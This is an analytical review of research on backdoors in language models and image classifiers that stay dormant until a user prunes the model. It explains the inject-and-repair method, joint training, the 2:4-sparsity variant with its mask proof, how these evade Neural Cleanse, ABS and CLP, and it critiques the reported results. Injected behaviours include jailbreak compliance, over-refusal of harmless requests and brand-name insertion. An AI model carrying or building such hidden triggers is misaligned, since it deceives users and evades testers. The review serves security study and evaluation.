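An idealised layer shows the rough size of this trade-off. Its weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, all its inputs are 1, each row has 4,000 weights, and the user removes the smallest 20% by magnitude. The cutoff is then about $0.25\sigma$. The table shows how many times larger the largest weight in the repair set could become before it reached the cutoff, and the most that the repaired weights in a row could together change the output.

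| Share repaired | Repaired weights per row | Room for the largest to grow | Greatest change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 20 times | $10\sigma$ |
| 5% | 200 | 4 times | $51\sigma$ |
| 10% | 400 | 2 times | $101\sigma$ |

Raising the repair share from 1% to 10% gives repair ten times as much capacity, but it leaves the largest repaired weights only a factor of two below the cutoff. Changes in the inputs, different calibration data or SparseGPT's adjustments could push some of them over the cutoff. At a repair share of 20%, the largest would start at the cutoff, so almost any growth would keep them from being pruned.

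A smaller repair set is not always removed more completely, since fewer weights have to make the same repair and each may need to grow more. With Wanda at 20% sparsity, pruning removed slightly less of the 1% repair set used for content injection than of the 5% set used for jailbreaks, in all five of the main models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it removed 99.2% of the smaller set and 99.7% of the larger one. The smaller set still left fewer repaired weights behind, about 0.008% of the model's weights compared with 0.015%. The two scenarios also involve different behaviours, so set size may not be the only reason the removal rates differ.

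### What happens when the repair share varies

Egashira and colleagues varied the repair share and measured attack success before and after pruning, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The best repair share depended on the injected behaviour.

For jailbreaks, repairing 1% of the weights was generally enough to return the unpruned model's attack success rate to its original low level. Repairing 10% noticeably weakened the attack after pruning. The main experiments repaired 5%, which seems to be more than was needed to hide the behaviour.

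Over-refusal needed a larger repair set, because with less than 5% the unpruned model still refused too many harmless questions. For content injection, a larger repair share made the chosen word rarer both before and after pruning, so an adversary who wants a cleaner unpruned model has to accept less misbehaviour in the pruned one. The main experiments used 1%, at the low end of the range, which preserves more of the pruned model's misbehaviour.

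The researchers offer hypotheses for these differences, which they did not test separately:

- **Jailbreak:** The original developer has already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so a few weights may be enough to bring the refusals back.
- **Over-refusal:** Repair has to restore useful answers to all sorts of questions, and producing a useful answer may be harder than refusing.
- **Content injection:** The base model has no habit of mentioning the chosen word. It may therefore learn to do so only superficially, which would make the behaviour easy to suppress both before and after pruning.

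The hypothesis about content injection is incomplete because, as the example neuron shows, repair cannot weaken the pruned model's misbehaviour if pruning removes all the repaired weights and changes nothing else. Some of the repair's effect must have survived, either in repaired weights that pruning did not remove or through SparseGPT's adjustments to the weights it kept. Superficial learning could then explain why the small part that survived has a large effect.

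Results for Llama3.1-8B fit this explanation. In the content-injection scenario, pruning with Wanda at 20% sparsity left 0.8% of the repaired weights in place, and the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time. At 50% sparsity, only 0.1% remained, and the success rate rose to 98.8%. In the jailbreak scenario, more repaired weights remained at 20% sparsity, but the attack still succeeded 93.3% of the time, so the jailbreak behaviour seems harder to suppress. Alternatively, training may have changed each weight in the smaller content-injection set more, so that each one left in place did more to hide the behaviour. Heavier pruning also removes many weights that neither step changed, which could affect the success rate too.

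### How the injection share matters

Injection uses 50% of the weights, while repair uses 5% or 1%. The injected behaviour therefore does not depend on any small group of weights, which makes injection less fragile than repair.

A share of 50% is also the largest that could survive intact if the user removed half of the weights and the adversary predicted the ranking perfectly. With an injection share of 70%, the same pruning would remove at least two-sevenths of the injected weights. With a share of 10%, nearly all of them would probably survive, but the adversary would have fewer weights for teaching the behaviour. Each would have to change more, which might do more harm to the model's other abilities.

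Pruning at 50% sparsity removes some injected weights near the cutoff, but this usually seems to matter little. With Wanda, over-refusal and content injection succeeded more often at 50% sparsity than at 20% in all five main models. The success rate fell most clearly in OLMo-2-7B's jailbreak scenario, from 91.7% to 80.7%. Losing a few injected weights may do little damage because those nearest the cutoff have the lowest scores in their group, so each typically has a fairly small effect on the output.

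The injected changes also have to work without the weights that pruning removes. Injection trains them with those weights still in place, so the behaviour could depend partly on weights in the frozen lower half. High success rates at 50% sparsity are evidence that this dependence was usually weak, at least when the pruning method did not change the kept weights.

### Why one score serves three pruning methods

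Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT all try to remove weights that matter little to the output, and SparseGPT's score is roughly the square of Wanda's, as shown earlier. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, found that weight size correlates strongly with both scores, so magnitude pruning removes largely the same weights as the other two methods.

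The adversary only needs the weights in the lowest 5% by Wanda to fall below the cutoffs of the other two methods as well, so the rankings can differ elsewhere. In the idealised layer with 20% sparsity, a weight at the edge of the 5% set could have an input up to four times smaller than usual, making the weight up to four times larger than its score suggests, and magnitude pruning would still remove it. A smaller repair set tolerates more disagreement between the methods, with a factor of about twenty for a 1% set.

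### How SparseGPT can restore the cancellation

As the two-weight row in an earlier section showed, SparseGPT can preserve much of the cancellation by adjusting the weights it keeps. The example neuron shows that the result can depend on the order of the weights, since SparseGPT adjusts only those to the right of the one it removes. Suppose the three repaired weights come first in the row, followed by 2.3, −1.0 and 0.8. All the inputs are identical, so the software can pass the effect of a removed weight on to the others without changing the output. Leaving aside the small constant that stabilises the calculation, it proceeds as follows:

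1. It removes the first −0.05 and lowers each of the five weights to its right by 0.01.
2. The second repaired weight is now −0.06. The software removes it and lowers each of the four weights to its right by 0.015.
3. The third is now −0.075. The software removes it and lowers each of the three remaining weights by 0.025.

The kept weights have each fallen by 0.05, to 2.25, −1.05 and 0.75. Their sum is 1.95, so the malicious behaviour doesn't appear, although SparseGPT removed the whole repair set. If the three repaired weights come last instead, SparseGPT has no kept weights to their right to adjust, so the output is 2.10 and the backdoor activates.

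In a real row, repaired weights are scattered among thousands of others, and their inputs are only partly correlated, so SparseGPT restores only part of the cancellation. The adversary's repair works most reliably when the repaired and injected weights have correlated inputs, but those correlations also help SparseGPT transfer the repair to the weights it keeps. A repair that relied on inputs active mainly during harmful requests might avoid this problem, because ordinary calibration text would provide little data on how those inputs behave.

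### Training both behaviours together

Injection and repair give the adversary no direct control over how the pruned model behaves. Zhan and colleagues note that the method separates the weights for each behaviour without imposing any further constraint between them. In their newer attack, they return to training both behaviours at once, by minimising

$$L_{\text{ben}}(\theta) + \sum_{T \in \mathcal{F}} \lambda_T\, L_{\text{mal}}(T(\theta))$$

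The first term rewards good behaviour in the released model. Each remaining term rewards malicious behaviour after a transformation $T$, such as pruning, and $\lambda_T$ sets its importance. The researchers imitate unstructured pruning by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and they choose a new sparsity at random for each batch. Tian and colleagues had applied the same principle to image classifiers, but the newer attack also covers quantization, the removal of whole blocks of layers, and merging, in which a user combines the weights of two models.

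Joint training keeps the simulated pruning up to date as the weights change, and the adversary can tell from the loss during training whether the pruned copy misbehaves. But the adversary has to run the model in several forms at each step, whereas injection and repair need only the unpruned model and the base model for comparison.

Zhan and colleagues tested four language models, three kinds of malicious behaviour and 13 transformations, for a total of 156 combinations. The attack success rate reached at least 20% in 137 of them. That threshold is low, and the result is better evidence of how many kinds of transformation can activate a single backdoor than of whether joint training works better than injection and repair for pruning alone.

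## Backdoors built for 2:4 sparsity

In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo and colleagues designed a backdoor for 2:4 sparsity alone, whereas Zhan and colleagues aimed one backdoor at many kinds of compression. Guo's team posted the first version in September 2025, a month before Egashira and colleagues' paper. Both teams' attacks have much the same two steps, but Guo's team attacked image classifiers, and their backdoor needs an input trigger as well as pruning. In a revised version, they added a formal guarantee that pruning will activate the backdoor, which the rigid 2:4 rule makes possible.

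### Which two weights survive

Mishra and colleagues describe a basic method, magnitude pruning, that removes the two weights smallest in magnitude from each group of four. The adversary can repeat this calculation exactly and does not have to guess the sparsity, because every pruned layer loses half its weights. Tian and colleagues' adversary, by contrast, had to estimate how an automatic tool would divide the pruning among layers.

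Two things remain uncertain. The user's software may prune only some types of layer, and it may reorder the weights before pruning them.

Reordering helps when large weights fall into the same group. *Channel Permutations for N:M Sparsity* (Pool and Yu, 2021) gives an example that includes a row with the groups (1.5, 0.6, 1.3, 0.5) and (8.8, 4.2, 8.9, 8.9). Without reordering, 2:4 pruning removes the 8.8 but keeps the 1.5 and the 1.3. Rearranging the columns of the weight table before pruning can spread the large weights over both groups. In the full example, which has two rows and eight columns, this raises the total size of the kept weights from 44.5 to 58.6, which is the maximum possible because it is the sum of the four largest weights in each row.

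This reordering is called channel permutation. It doesn't slow the model down, and it doesn't change the unpruned model's answers, because the software rearranges the previous layer's outputs to match. Finding a good order is hard because all the rows have to share it. A layer with 16 input columns has 2.6 million distinct groupings, and one with 32 has nearly 60 quintillion. NVIDIA's software therefore improves the order step by step, with some random swaps to avoid getting stuck.

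Reordering weights before 2:4 pruning helps small networks most. SqueezeNet v1.0, a compact image classifier, lost 4.0 percentage points of accuracy after ordinary 2:4 pruning and retraining, but gained 0.6 points when Pool and Yu reordered its weights first. For ResNet-50, reordering changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Guo's team tested mostly large networks like ResNet-50, whose users have the least reason to reorder.

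### Embedding and hiding

The adversary works out which weights 2:4 pruning would keep, then trains the backdoor into them. Guo and colleagues call this backdoor training, and it corresponds to injection. In the hiding phase, which corresponds to repair, the adversary freezes the kept weights and trains only the ones that pruning will remove, until the trigger no longer activates the backdoor in the unpruned model.

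The table uses made-up numbers to show how one group of four weights changes during the attack. All four inputs are 1, and the malicious behaviour appears when the output exceeds 1.7.

| Stage | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, −0.1 | 1.5 |
| After embedding | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, −0.1 | 1.9 |
| After hiding (released model) | 0.9, −0.2, 0.9, −0.1 | 1.5 |
| After 2:4 pruning | 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 |

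Hiding only flips the sign of the 0.2. Pruning ignores signs, so the flipped weight is exactly as likely to go as before.

If the user doesn't reorder the weights, the adversary has even more room to hide the backdoor. Each removed weight can take any value smaller in magnitude than the two kept weights in its group, here anything between −0.9 and 0.9. The adversary can also use every removed weight, which is half of each pruned layer, whereas Egashira and colleagues repaired at most 5% of the weights.

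### What the guarantee covers

The revised abstract promises "formal guarantees that the attack will be successfully activated after sparsification". To include reordering, Guo and colleagues first prove that it doesn't take pruning outside the adversary's reach. Let $P$ be a reordering of the columns, $x$ the layer's inputs and $M$ a mask, a table with 1 for each kept weight and 0 for each removed one. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two tables entry by entry. For a linear layer $f$,

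$$f(xP;\, M \odot WP) = f(x;\, MP^{\top} \odot W)$$

The left side reorders the inputs and weights, then prunes. The right side keeps the original order and applies the mask with its columns moved back. The results are identical, so pruning with reordering is still equivalent to zeroing specific original weights, and the adversary can calculate which ones.

However, the adversary calculates that set before hiding the backdoor, and the user prunes the model afterwards, so the mask must stay the same when the removed weights change. Without reordering, it is enough that each removed weight stays smaller than both kept weights in its group. This is not enough with reordering, because a removed weight that has grown might be moved to a different group with smaller weights and be kept.

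A stricter condition covers both cases. Suppose the software always finds the mask that keeps the greatest total weight size, and suppose hiding never makes a removed weight larger. Write $W_b$ for the weights after embedding, $W_r$ for the released weights, $M$ for the mask that is best for $W_b$, and $N$ for any other mask the software could choose. Adding up over all the weights,

$$\sum N\,|W_r| \;\leq\; \sum N\,|W_b| \;\leq\; \sum M\,|W_b| \;=\; \sum M\,|W_r|$$

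The first inequality holds because hiding made no weight larger, and the next because $M$ was the best mask for $W_b$. The final equality holds because hiding left the kept weights alone. So $M$ is still the best mask, apart from possible ties, and

$$M \odot W_r = M \odot W_b$$

The user's pruned model therefore has exactly the weights the adversary would get by pruning the model right after embedding the backdoor. This assumes that the hiding step also doesn't change parameters that pruning never affects, such as biases.

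The argument shows which weights survive pruning, but not that they produce the malicious behaviour. Embedding might have failed, or the backdoor might depend partly on removed weights. A proof about masks therefore isn't enough to justify "successfully activated", and the adversary has to test for it. They only need to prune the model and measure the attack success rate once, after embedding, because hiding won't change the result.

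The assumption about the software is only approximately true. Pool and Yu tested their recommended search on 25 random tables small enough to check every order, and it found the best order for 15 of them. Because the search uses random swaps, two runs can also produce different orders. But the search starts from the existing order, so the software keeps that order if it is already the best.

### Results with NVIDIA's and PyTorch's software

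Guo and colleagues attacked ten networks. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with four fully connected layers (linear layers that link every input to every output). It classified handwritten digits from MNIST. Eight were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. It was trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

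The first version's abstract gives an attack success rate below 10% before pruning and above 99% afterwards, regardless of the network. The revised abstract omits these figures.

The original attack worked on convolutional networks only if the user pruned with NVIDIA's software, which prunes both convolutional and fully connected layers. PyTorch's 2:4 software prunes only fully connected layers, so the weights that hid the backdoor remained in the convolutional layers and the backdoor stayed dormant.

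To get around this, the researchers hid the backdoor using only the fully connected layers. Most convolutional networks have just one such layer, which has too few weights, so the researchers replaced it with three. A user who lists the network's layers could notice that it no longer has the standard design.

The table gives attack success rates for SUS-F, a variant of this modified attack, on six of the ten networks. Results on the other four were similar.

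| Network | Before pruning | NVIDIA, original order | NVIDIA, reordered | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.3% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet18 | 3.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| VGG19 | 0.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 5.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| WideResNet101 | 4.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Both versions of the paper give the same PyTorch figures for these six networks.

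The MLP's 94.6% contradicts the first abstract's claim of more than 99% for every network. Reordering probably caused the shortfall, since the same model reached 100% without it. The modification can't have caused it, because an MLP already has only fully connected layers. A second variant, SUS-R, avoided the loss, reaching 100% on the MLP in all three tests.

SUS-R has a different weakness on the MLP. Before pruning, the model already gave the adversary's label to 9.5% of images with the trigger. A clean digit classifier with about 97% accuracy would presumably do so much less often. The backdoor is therefore probably not fully dormant by the standard of matching the base model, and a tester who knew the trigger could find it.

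In all these tests, pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1 percentage point, and sometimes raised it slightly. A user who sees no drop in accuracy has less reason to retrain, which helps the adversary.

In the revised version, Guo and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a late layer in two of the networks, once over clean images and once over images with the trigger. The two averages looked very similar in the released model and clearly different after pruning. This suggests that hiding the backdoor suppresses the network's response to the trigger before the last step, although averages can conceal differences between individual images.

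The revised version also reports that the attack outperforms earlier backdoors activated by compression, including Tian and colleagues'. This is to be expected under 2:4 sparsity, because Tian and colleagues trained their backdoor to appear when whole filters are removed, while 2:4 pruning only removes some of the weights within each filter. The older attack could easily do better under filter pruning.

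### Defences and fine-tuning

The first version includes tests of three standard defences, all applied to the released model before pruning, as a model hub might do.

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network give that class's label to every image. A backdoor should make the target class's patch unusually small. If $m$ is the median patch size and $d$ the median distance from $m$, the defence flags a class whose patch is smaller than

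$$m - 2 \times 1.4826 \times d$$

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 18 models tested, though it came close in some cases. For the SUS-R version of WideResNet50, the target class's patch had a size of 67, against a cutoff of 62. The target class also had the smallest patch of all ten classes in 11 of the 18 models, when chance would give about two. Hiding the backdoor may therefore leave a faint trace that the cutoff is too strict to catch. But every model had the same target class, and that class might have small patches in clean models too. The published table has no clean models for comparison.

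Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the output of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that make the model assign every image to the same class. The true target class was never among its top three candidates. The researchers left the vision transformer out of both the ABS and Neural Cleanse tests because ABS does not support that design and Neural Cleanse would have taken about 40 days to check 200 classes.

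Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) tries to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. It deletes channels that can amplify their inputs unusually strongly. After CLP and then 2:4 pruning, the attack still succeeded at least 96.9% of the time. One reason may be that the hiding weights cancel the backdoor's effect in the unpruned model, so no channel stands out. CLP also deletes whole rows of weights, which leaves the groups of four in other rows unchanged, so 2:4 pruning still removes the hiding weights there.

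The researchers then fine-tuned the pruned models on 10% of the training data, and the attack success rate stayed at 99.7% or higher. Mishra and colleagues recommend repeating the full training, so this result doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive their procedure. Fine-tuning before pruning changes the weights and can reorder them within a group, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### One pattern or many

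Egashira and colleagues could only measure how often they correctly predicted which weights would be removed, and they could not rule out a worse result with other settings. An adversary with a guarantee knows that pruning will remove every weight used to hide the backdoor, provided the guarantee's assumptions hold. The adversary can therefore use far more weights for hiding without leaving a safety margin.

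However, the backdoor may fail with any other kind of pruning. Suppose large and small weights are scattered at random through a layer, and a user prunes a model built for 2:4 sparsity by weight size alone, without the 2:4 pattern. At 50% sparsity, pruning would leave about 19% of the hiding weights in place and remove about 19% of the weights that carry the backdoor. At 20% sparsity, about 61% of the hiding weights would survive, which might well be enough to keep the backdoor dormant. In both cases, pruning removes almost all of Egashira and colleagues' much smaller repair set.

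A user who chooses 2:4 may still select the weights differently. Wanda and SparseGPT do not always remove the two smallest weights in a group. *PermLLM* (2025) describes how to learn the column order for language models by training, instead of searching for the order that keeps the largest weights. The inequality above applies to software that maximises total weight size, so it does not cover a learned order.

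## What the evaluations measure

Even an adversary who can prove which weights will survive pruning has to measure how the pruned model behaves. A high attack success rate after pruning can come from a backdoor, ordinary pruning damage, or misbehaviour that was already present before pruning. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to test the base model and the released model, each before and after pruning.

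### Four attack success rates

In the earlier notation, with $M$ for the released model, $M_0$ for the base model, $P$ for pruning and $R$ for the attack success rate, the backdoor's contribution after pruning is

$$\Delta = R(P(M)) - R(P(M_0))$$

In the jailbreak tests by Egashira and colleagues, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B complied with 93.0% of harmful requests after being pruned with Wanda at 50% sparsity. The base model, pruned the same way, complied with 22.0%, so the backdoor added 71 percentage points.

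Leaving out $R(P(M_0))$ can make a failed attack look successful. Pruning the backdoored Llama3.1-8B with SparseGPT to 2:4 sparsity raised its rate from 2.0% to 19.3%, but the pruned base model reached 18.7%, a difference of two requests in a test of 300.

A tester needs $R(M_0)$, the base model's rate of compliance with harmful requests, to judge whether the backdoor is dormant. Before pruning, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests, close to its base model's 7.7%, so the 9.3% alone doesn't indicate a leak. The backdoored Mistral-7B complied with 6.7% before pruning, compared with 43.7% for its base model, an improvement in safety that a user might notice and welcome.

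Without $R(M)$, an ordinary backdoor could be mistaken for a pruning-activated one. For comparison, Evans and Tanner trained a control model whose backdoor succeeded on 100% of questions containing the trigger, both before and after pruning at 20% sparsity. Tests of the pruned model alone would not have shown that this backdoor worked equally well without pruning.

Comparing how much pruning raises each model's rate can mislead when the two models start from different levels. With SparseGPT at 2:4 sparsity, the rate rose by 49.0 points for the backdoored Mistral-7B and by 18.6 points for its base model. The backdoored model still ended up with a lower rate, 55.7% compared with 62.3%, so a user who pruned it this way was no worse off than one who pruned the base model.

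An evaluation also has to measure general ability in all four states, because a model can have a low attack success rate by being too damaged to comply. For example, magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity left the honest Qwen2.5-7B unable to program or do school mathematics, and also lowered its jailbreak rate from 7.7% to 5.7%.

### How the language-model study was set up

Egashira and colleagues attacked five main instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made a separate backdoored version of each model for each of the three behaviours and pruned every version in seven ways: magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity, and Wanda and SparseGPT each at 20%, 50% and 2:4 sparsity. This gives 105 combinations of model, behaviour and pruning setting.

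| Behaviour | Test questions | What counts as a success | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection | A harmfulness score of 4 or 5 out of 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, a language model |
| Over-refusal | 1,500 harmless requests from the Dolly collection | A refusal that gives a reason | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Content injection | The same 1,500 requests | At least one mention of "McDonald's" | A search for the word |

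For over-refusal and content injection, the researchers first had to produce stronger training examples. An existing dataset for teaching models to refuse contained many answers that did not refuse. The answers in their new content-injection examples repeat the brand name as often as possible, although a single mention counts as a success in the test.

The evaluations measure general ability with five benchmarks. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. These three are multiple-choice, and random guessing scores about 25% on each. In HumanEval the model writes short programs, and in GSM8K it solves school mathematics problems. Guessing scores almost nothing on these two, so an average of about 15% across all five means the model has no measurable ability.

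The number of test questions limits how precise the rates can be. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way with 300 questions and 2.5 points with 1,500. A difference of a few points in jailbreak rates may therefore be due to chance.

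### Jailbreak results

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each backdoored model complied with. The figure in brackets is for the base model in the same state. Egashira and colleagues also attacked two larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, using the settings they had chosen for the smaller ones.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude 20% | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | Wanda 2:4 | SparseGPT 20% | SparseGPT 50% | SparseGPT 2:4 |
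|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 (0.0) | 89.3 (0.0) | 87.3 (0.0) | 91.0 (1.7) | 75.7 (6.0) | 64.7 (0.0) | 80.3 (0.3) | 30.3 (2.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (9.0) | 93.3 (6.7) | 92.3 (16.3) | 63.7 (29.3) | 22.0 (6.0) | 36.0 (14.3) | 19.3 (18.7) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.7 (43.7) | 93.7 (44.3) | 96.3 (43.3) | 91.7 (53.3) | 79.7 (70.0) | 59.7 (43.0) | 78.3 (54.7) | 55.7 (62.3) |
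| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (3.0) | 94.3 (2.7) | 91.7 (2.3) | 80.7 (3.7) | 75.3 (21.7) | 92.7 (3.3) | 89.3 (5.0) | 70.7 (17.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 (7.7) | 95.7 (8.0) | 93.0 (9.3) | 93.0 (22.0) | 76.7 (29.0) | 78.7 (9.0) | 86.7 (17.3) | 50.7 (25.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.7 (3.0) | 95.0 (2.3) | 95.0 (2.0) | 93.3 (3.7) | 88.0 (13.3) | 51.3 (2.7) | 85.0 (3.3) | 39.0 (3.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.0 (4.0) | 91.0 (3.0) | 90.3 (4.3) | 90.7 (6.7) | 87.0 (7.0) | 19.0 (2.3) | 41.0 (3.0) | 18.3 (7.3) |

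With magnitude pruning, and with Wanda at 20% or 50%, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on every model. The effect is clearest in Gemma-2-9B, where neither the base model nor the backdoored version complied with any of the 300 requests before pruning. After any of these three kinds of pruning, the base model complied with at most 1.7% of the requests, and the backdoored version complied with about 90%.

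Results depend much more on the model under SparseGPT than under Wanda. Among the Qwen models, the attack's success rate under SparseGPT at 20% sparsity fell from 78.7% to 51.3% to 19.0% as size increased. Under Wanda at 20% and 50%, size made almost no difference. Larger models may be harder to attack through SparseGPT, or the training settings may not have suited them, but three models from one family are too few to tell which.

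### Over-refusal and content injection

The next table gives attack success rates, as percentages, for the other two behaviours. The columns for the five main models show the lowest and highest rates. The table omits the base models because none exceeded 8.7% for over-refusal or 0.1% for content injection in any of these states.

| Pruning | Over-refusal, five main models | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Content injection, five main models | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
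|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5–2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1–1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Magnitude 20% | 92.7–97.0 | 84.8 | 96.7 | 61.5–94.3 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| Wanda 20% | 91.1–95.2 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 27.3–75.5 | 82.9 | 76.7 |
| Wanda 50% | 95.5–98.4 | 93.3 | 99.5 | 96.6–99.5 | 91.8 | 97.9 |
| Wanda 2:4 | 63.2–98.8 | 96.5 | 90.3 | 62.5–96.1 | 37.7 | 30.0 |
| SparseGPT 20% | 25.1–78.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 1.7–24.9 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
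| SparseGPT 50% | 44.6–98.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 9.4–62.1 | 65.8 | 23.5 |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 18.7–57.7 | 31.9 | 16.5 | 4.7–34.7 | 14.0 | 0.6 |

The content injection rate under SparseGPT never exceeded 66% and was usually far lower. The lowest rate was 0.6%, or about nine answers in 1,500, for the 32-billion-weight model at 2:4 sparsity. Since the base model never mentioned the brand, those nine answers suggest that pruning activated some of the behaviour, but most users would never see it.

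The content-injection backdoor was also slightly active before pruning. The unpruned Gemma-2-9B mentioned the brand in 1.1% of its answers, about 16 out of 1,500, while its base model never did. A tester who knew which word to look for could find these mentions without pruning the model, but one who didn't would have to notice a few odd answers among many ordinary ones.

### How well the summary claims hold

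Egashira and colleagues say in their abstract that the model "consistently exhibits strong malicious behaviors" after any of the three pruning methods. They report success rates of up to 95.7% for jailbreaks, 98.7% for over-refusal and 99.5% for content injection. These figures are accurate, and the full tables contain even higher ones for jailbreaks and over-refusal. But they are maximum rates, so they are weak evidence that the model behaves this way consistently.

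The success rate exceeded 90% in 11 of the 15 combinations with magnitude pruning and in 28 of the 45 with Wanda. With SparseGPT it exceeded 90% in only 2 of 45, both with OLMo-2-7B. The median success rate was 93.7% for magnitude pruning, 92.4% for Wanda and 47.9% for SparseGPT. The introduction's claim of rates above 90% "across all three pruning algorithms" is true only in the sense that each algorithm exceeded 90% at least once.

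In 95 of the 105 combinations, the pruned backdoored model's rate of misbehaviour was over 10 percentage points higher than the pruned base model's. Nine of the ten exceptions involve SparseGPT. The pruned base model misbehaved more often in only one combination, Mistral-7B's jailbreak test with SparseGPT at 2:4.

The researchers also write that their attack always raised the success rate well beyond what pruning alone did in the jailbreak scenario. The results for Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at 2:4 sparsity with SparseGPT contradict this. The paper's formal criteria for success allow such cases because they compare the attacked model's rate after pruning with its rate before pruning, not with the pruned base model's rate.

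### Ability before pruning

A backdoored model that performs badly may never attract users, so the adversary wants it to score about as well as the base model. Egashira and colleagues report no significant loss. For the jailbreak version of Qwen2.5-7B, they give an average change of −2.9 points across five benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The standard deviation measures how much the change varied between benchmarks, so it can't show whether the average loss is due to chance.

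The effect varied widely across benchmarks. On GSM8K, the unpruned backdoored model scored 68.5%, compared with 80.1% for its base. GSM8K has more than 1,300 test questions, so this 11.6-point drop is far too large to be sampling error. On the other four benchmarks, the model's scores ranged from 2.4 points below the base to 2.0 points above it.

The attack didn't always lower mathematics scores. The over-refusal and content-injection versions of the same model scored higher than the base on GSM8K, at 82.0% and 84.1%, and the jailbreak version of Gemma-2-9B rose from 79.5% to 81.8%. A user who compared the weaker Qwen model with the original would notice a difference in mathematics, but she might reasonably attribute it to careless fine-tuning, which can also lower scores.

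An average can also hide a change in how often a model refuses. In the jailbreak scenario, the unpruned Llama3.1-8B refused 3.9% of harmless requests, compared with 0.5% for its base model. Both rates are low, but on 1,500 requests they amount to roughly 58 and 8 refusals, respectively.

Two models with the same average score may fail on different questions. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of quantization by Dutta and colleagues in which between 5% and 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, even though overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. Attack success rates have the same limitation. The unpruned Qwen2.5-7B complied with 28 of the 300 harmful requests and its base model with 23, but the rates alone don't show whether these were largely the same requests.

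### What pruning does to honest models

The next table gives the average benchmark score for the jailbreak versions in the study by Egashira and colleagues, before and after pruning with Wanda. The bracketed figure is again for the base model.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | Wanda 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.7 (70.3) | 70.8 (70.3) | 56.8 (62.3) | 39.7 (47.5) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.4 (67.3) | 65.5 (67.6) | 38.6 (44.8) | 20.2 (22.1) |
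| Mistral-7B | 56.7 (58.2) | 55.9 (57.9) | 43.2 (47.2) | 29.0 (32.2) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 62.8 (63.3) | 61.0 (62.6) | 46.6 (51.5) | 30.9 (36.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 (71.2) | 69.5 (70.4) | 55.2 (57.0) | 33.2 (37.6) |

Pruning at 20% sparsity hardly affected the honest models. At 50% they lost between 8 and 22.5 points. At 2:4 sparsity, no honest model kept more than 68% of its original average score, and Llama3.1-8B came close to random guessing. At these heavier settings, the backdoored models scored 1.8 to 7.8 points lower than honest ones pruned the same way. A user without the pruned base model for comparison would probably not notice this gap, because honest models differ from one another by much more.

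*UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested pruning on models without backdoors and found the same kind of damage. Wanda at 50% sparsity lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 76.8% to 19.5%, and 2:4 sparsity lowered it to 4.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell less, from 86.7% to 75.8% at 50% sparsity and to 39.4% at 2:4 sparsity.

They also found that pruned models keep factual knowledge much better than multi-step reasoning. After pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B retained 84% of its performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Three of the five benchmarks that Egashira's team averaged are multiple-choice, so their averages probably make pruned models look more useful than they are.

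Pruning affects refusals differently from ability. In Egashira and colleagues' base models, 20% sparsity changed the jailbreak rate by less than 2 percentage points. Wanda pruning at 2:4 sparsity raised it from under 8% to 29.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.3% for Llama3.1-8B. In *Pruning for Protection* (2024), pruning 10% to 30% of the weights made chat models refuse more jailbreak prompts, and only heavier pruning made them less safe. The gain was largest for LLaMA-2 Chat, the model with the most safety training, and minimal for Mistral Instruct. The effect of moderate pruning on refusals may therefore depend on the model and the prompts.

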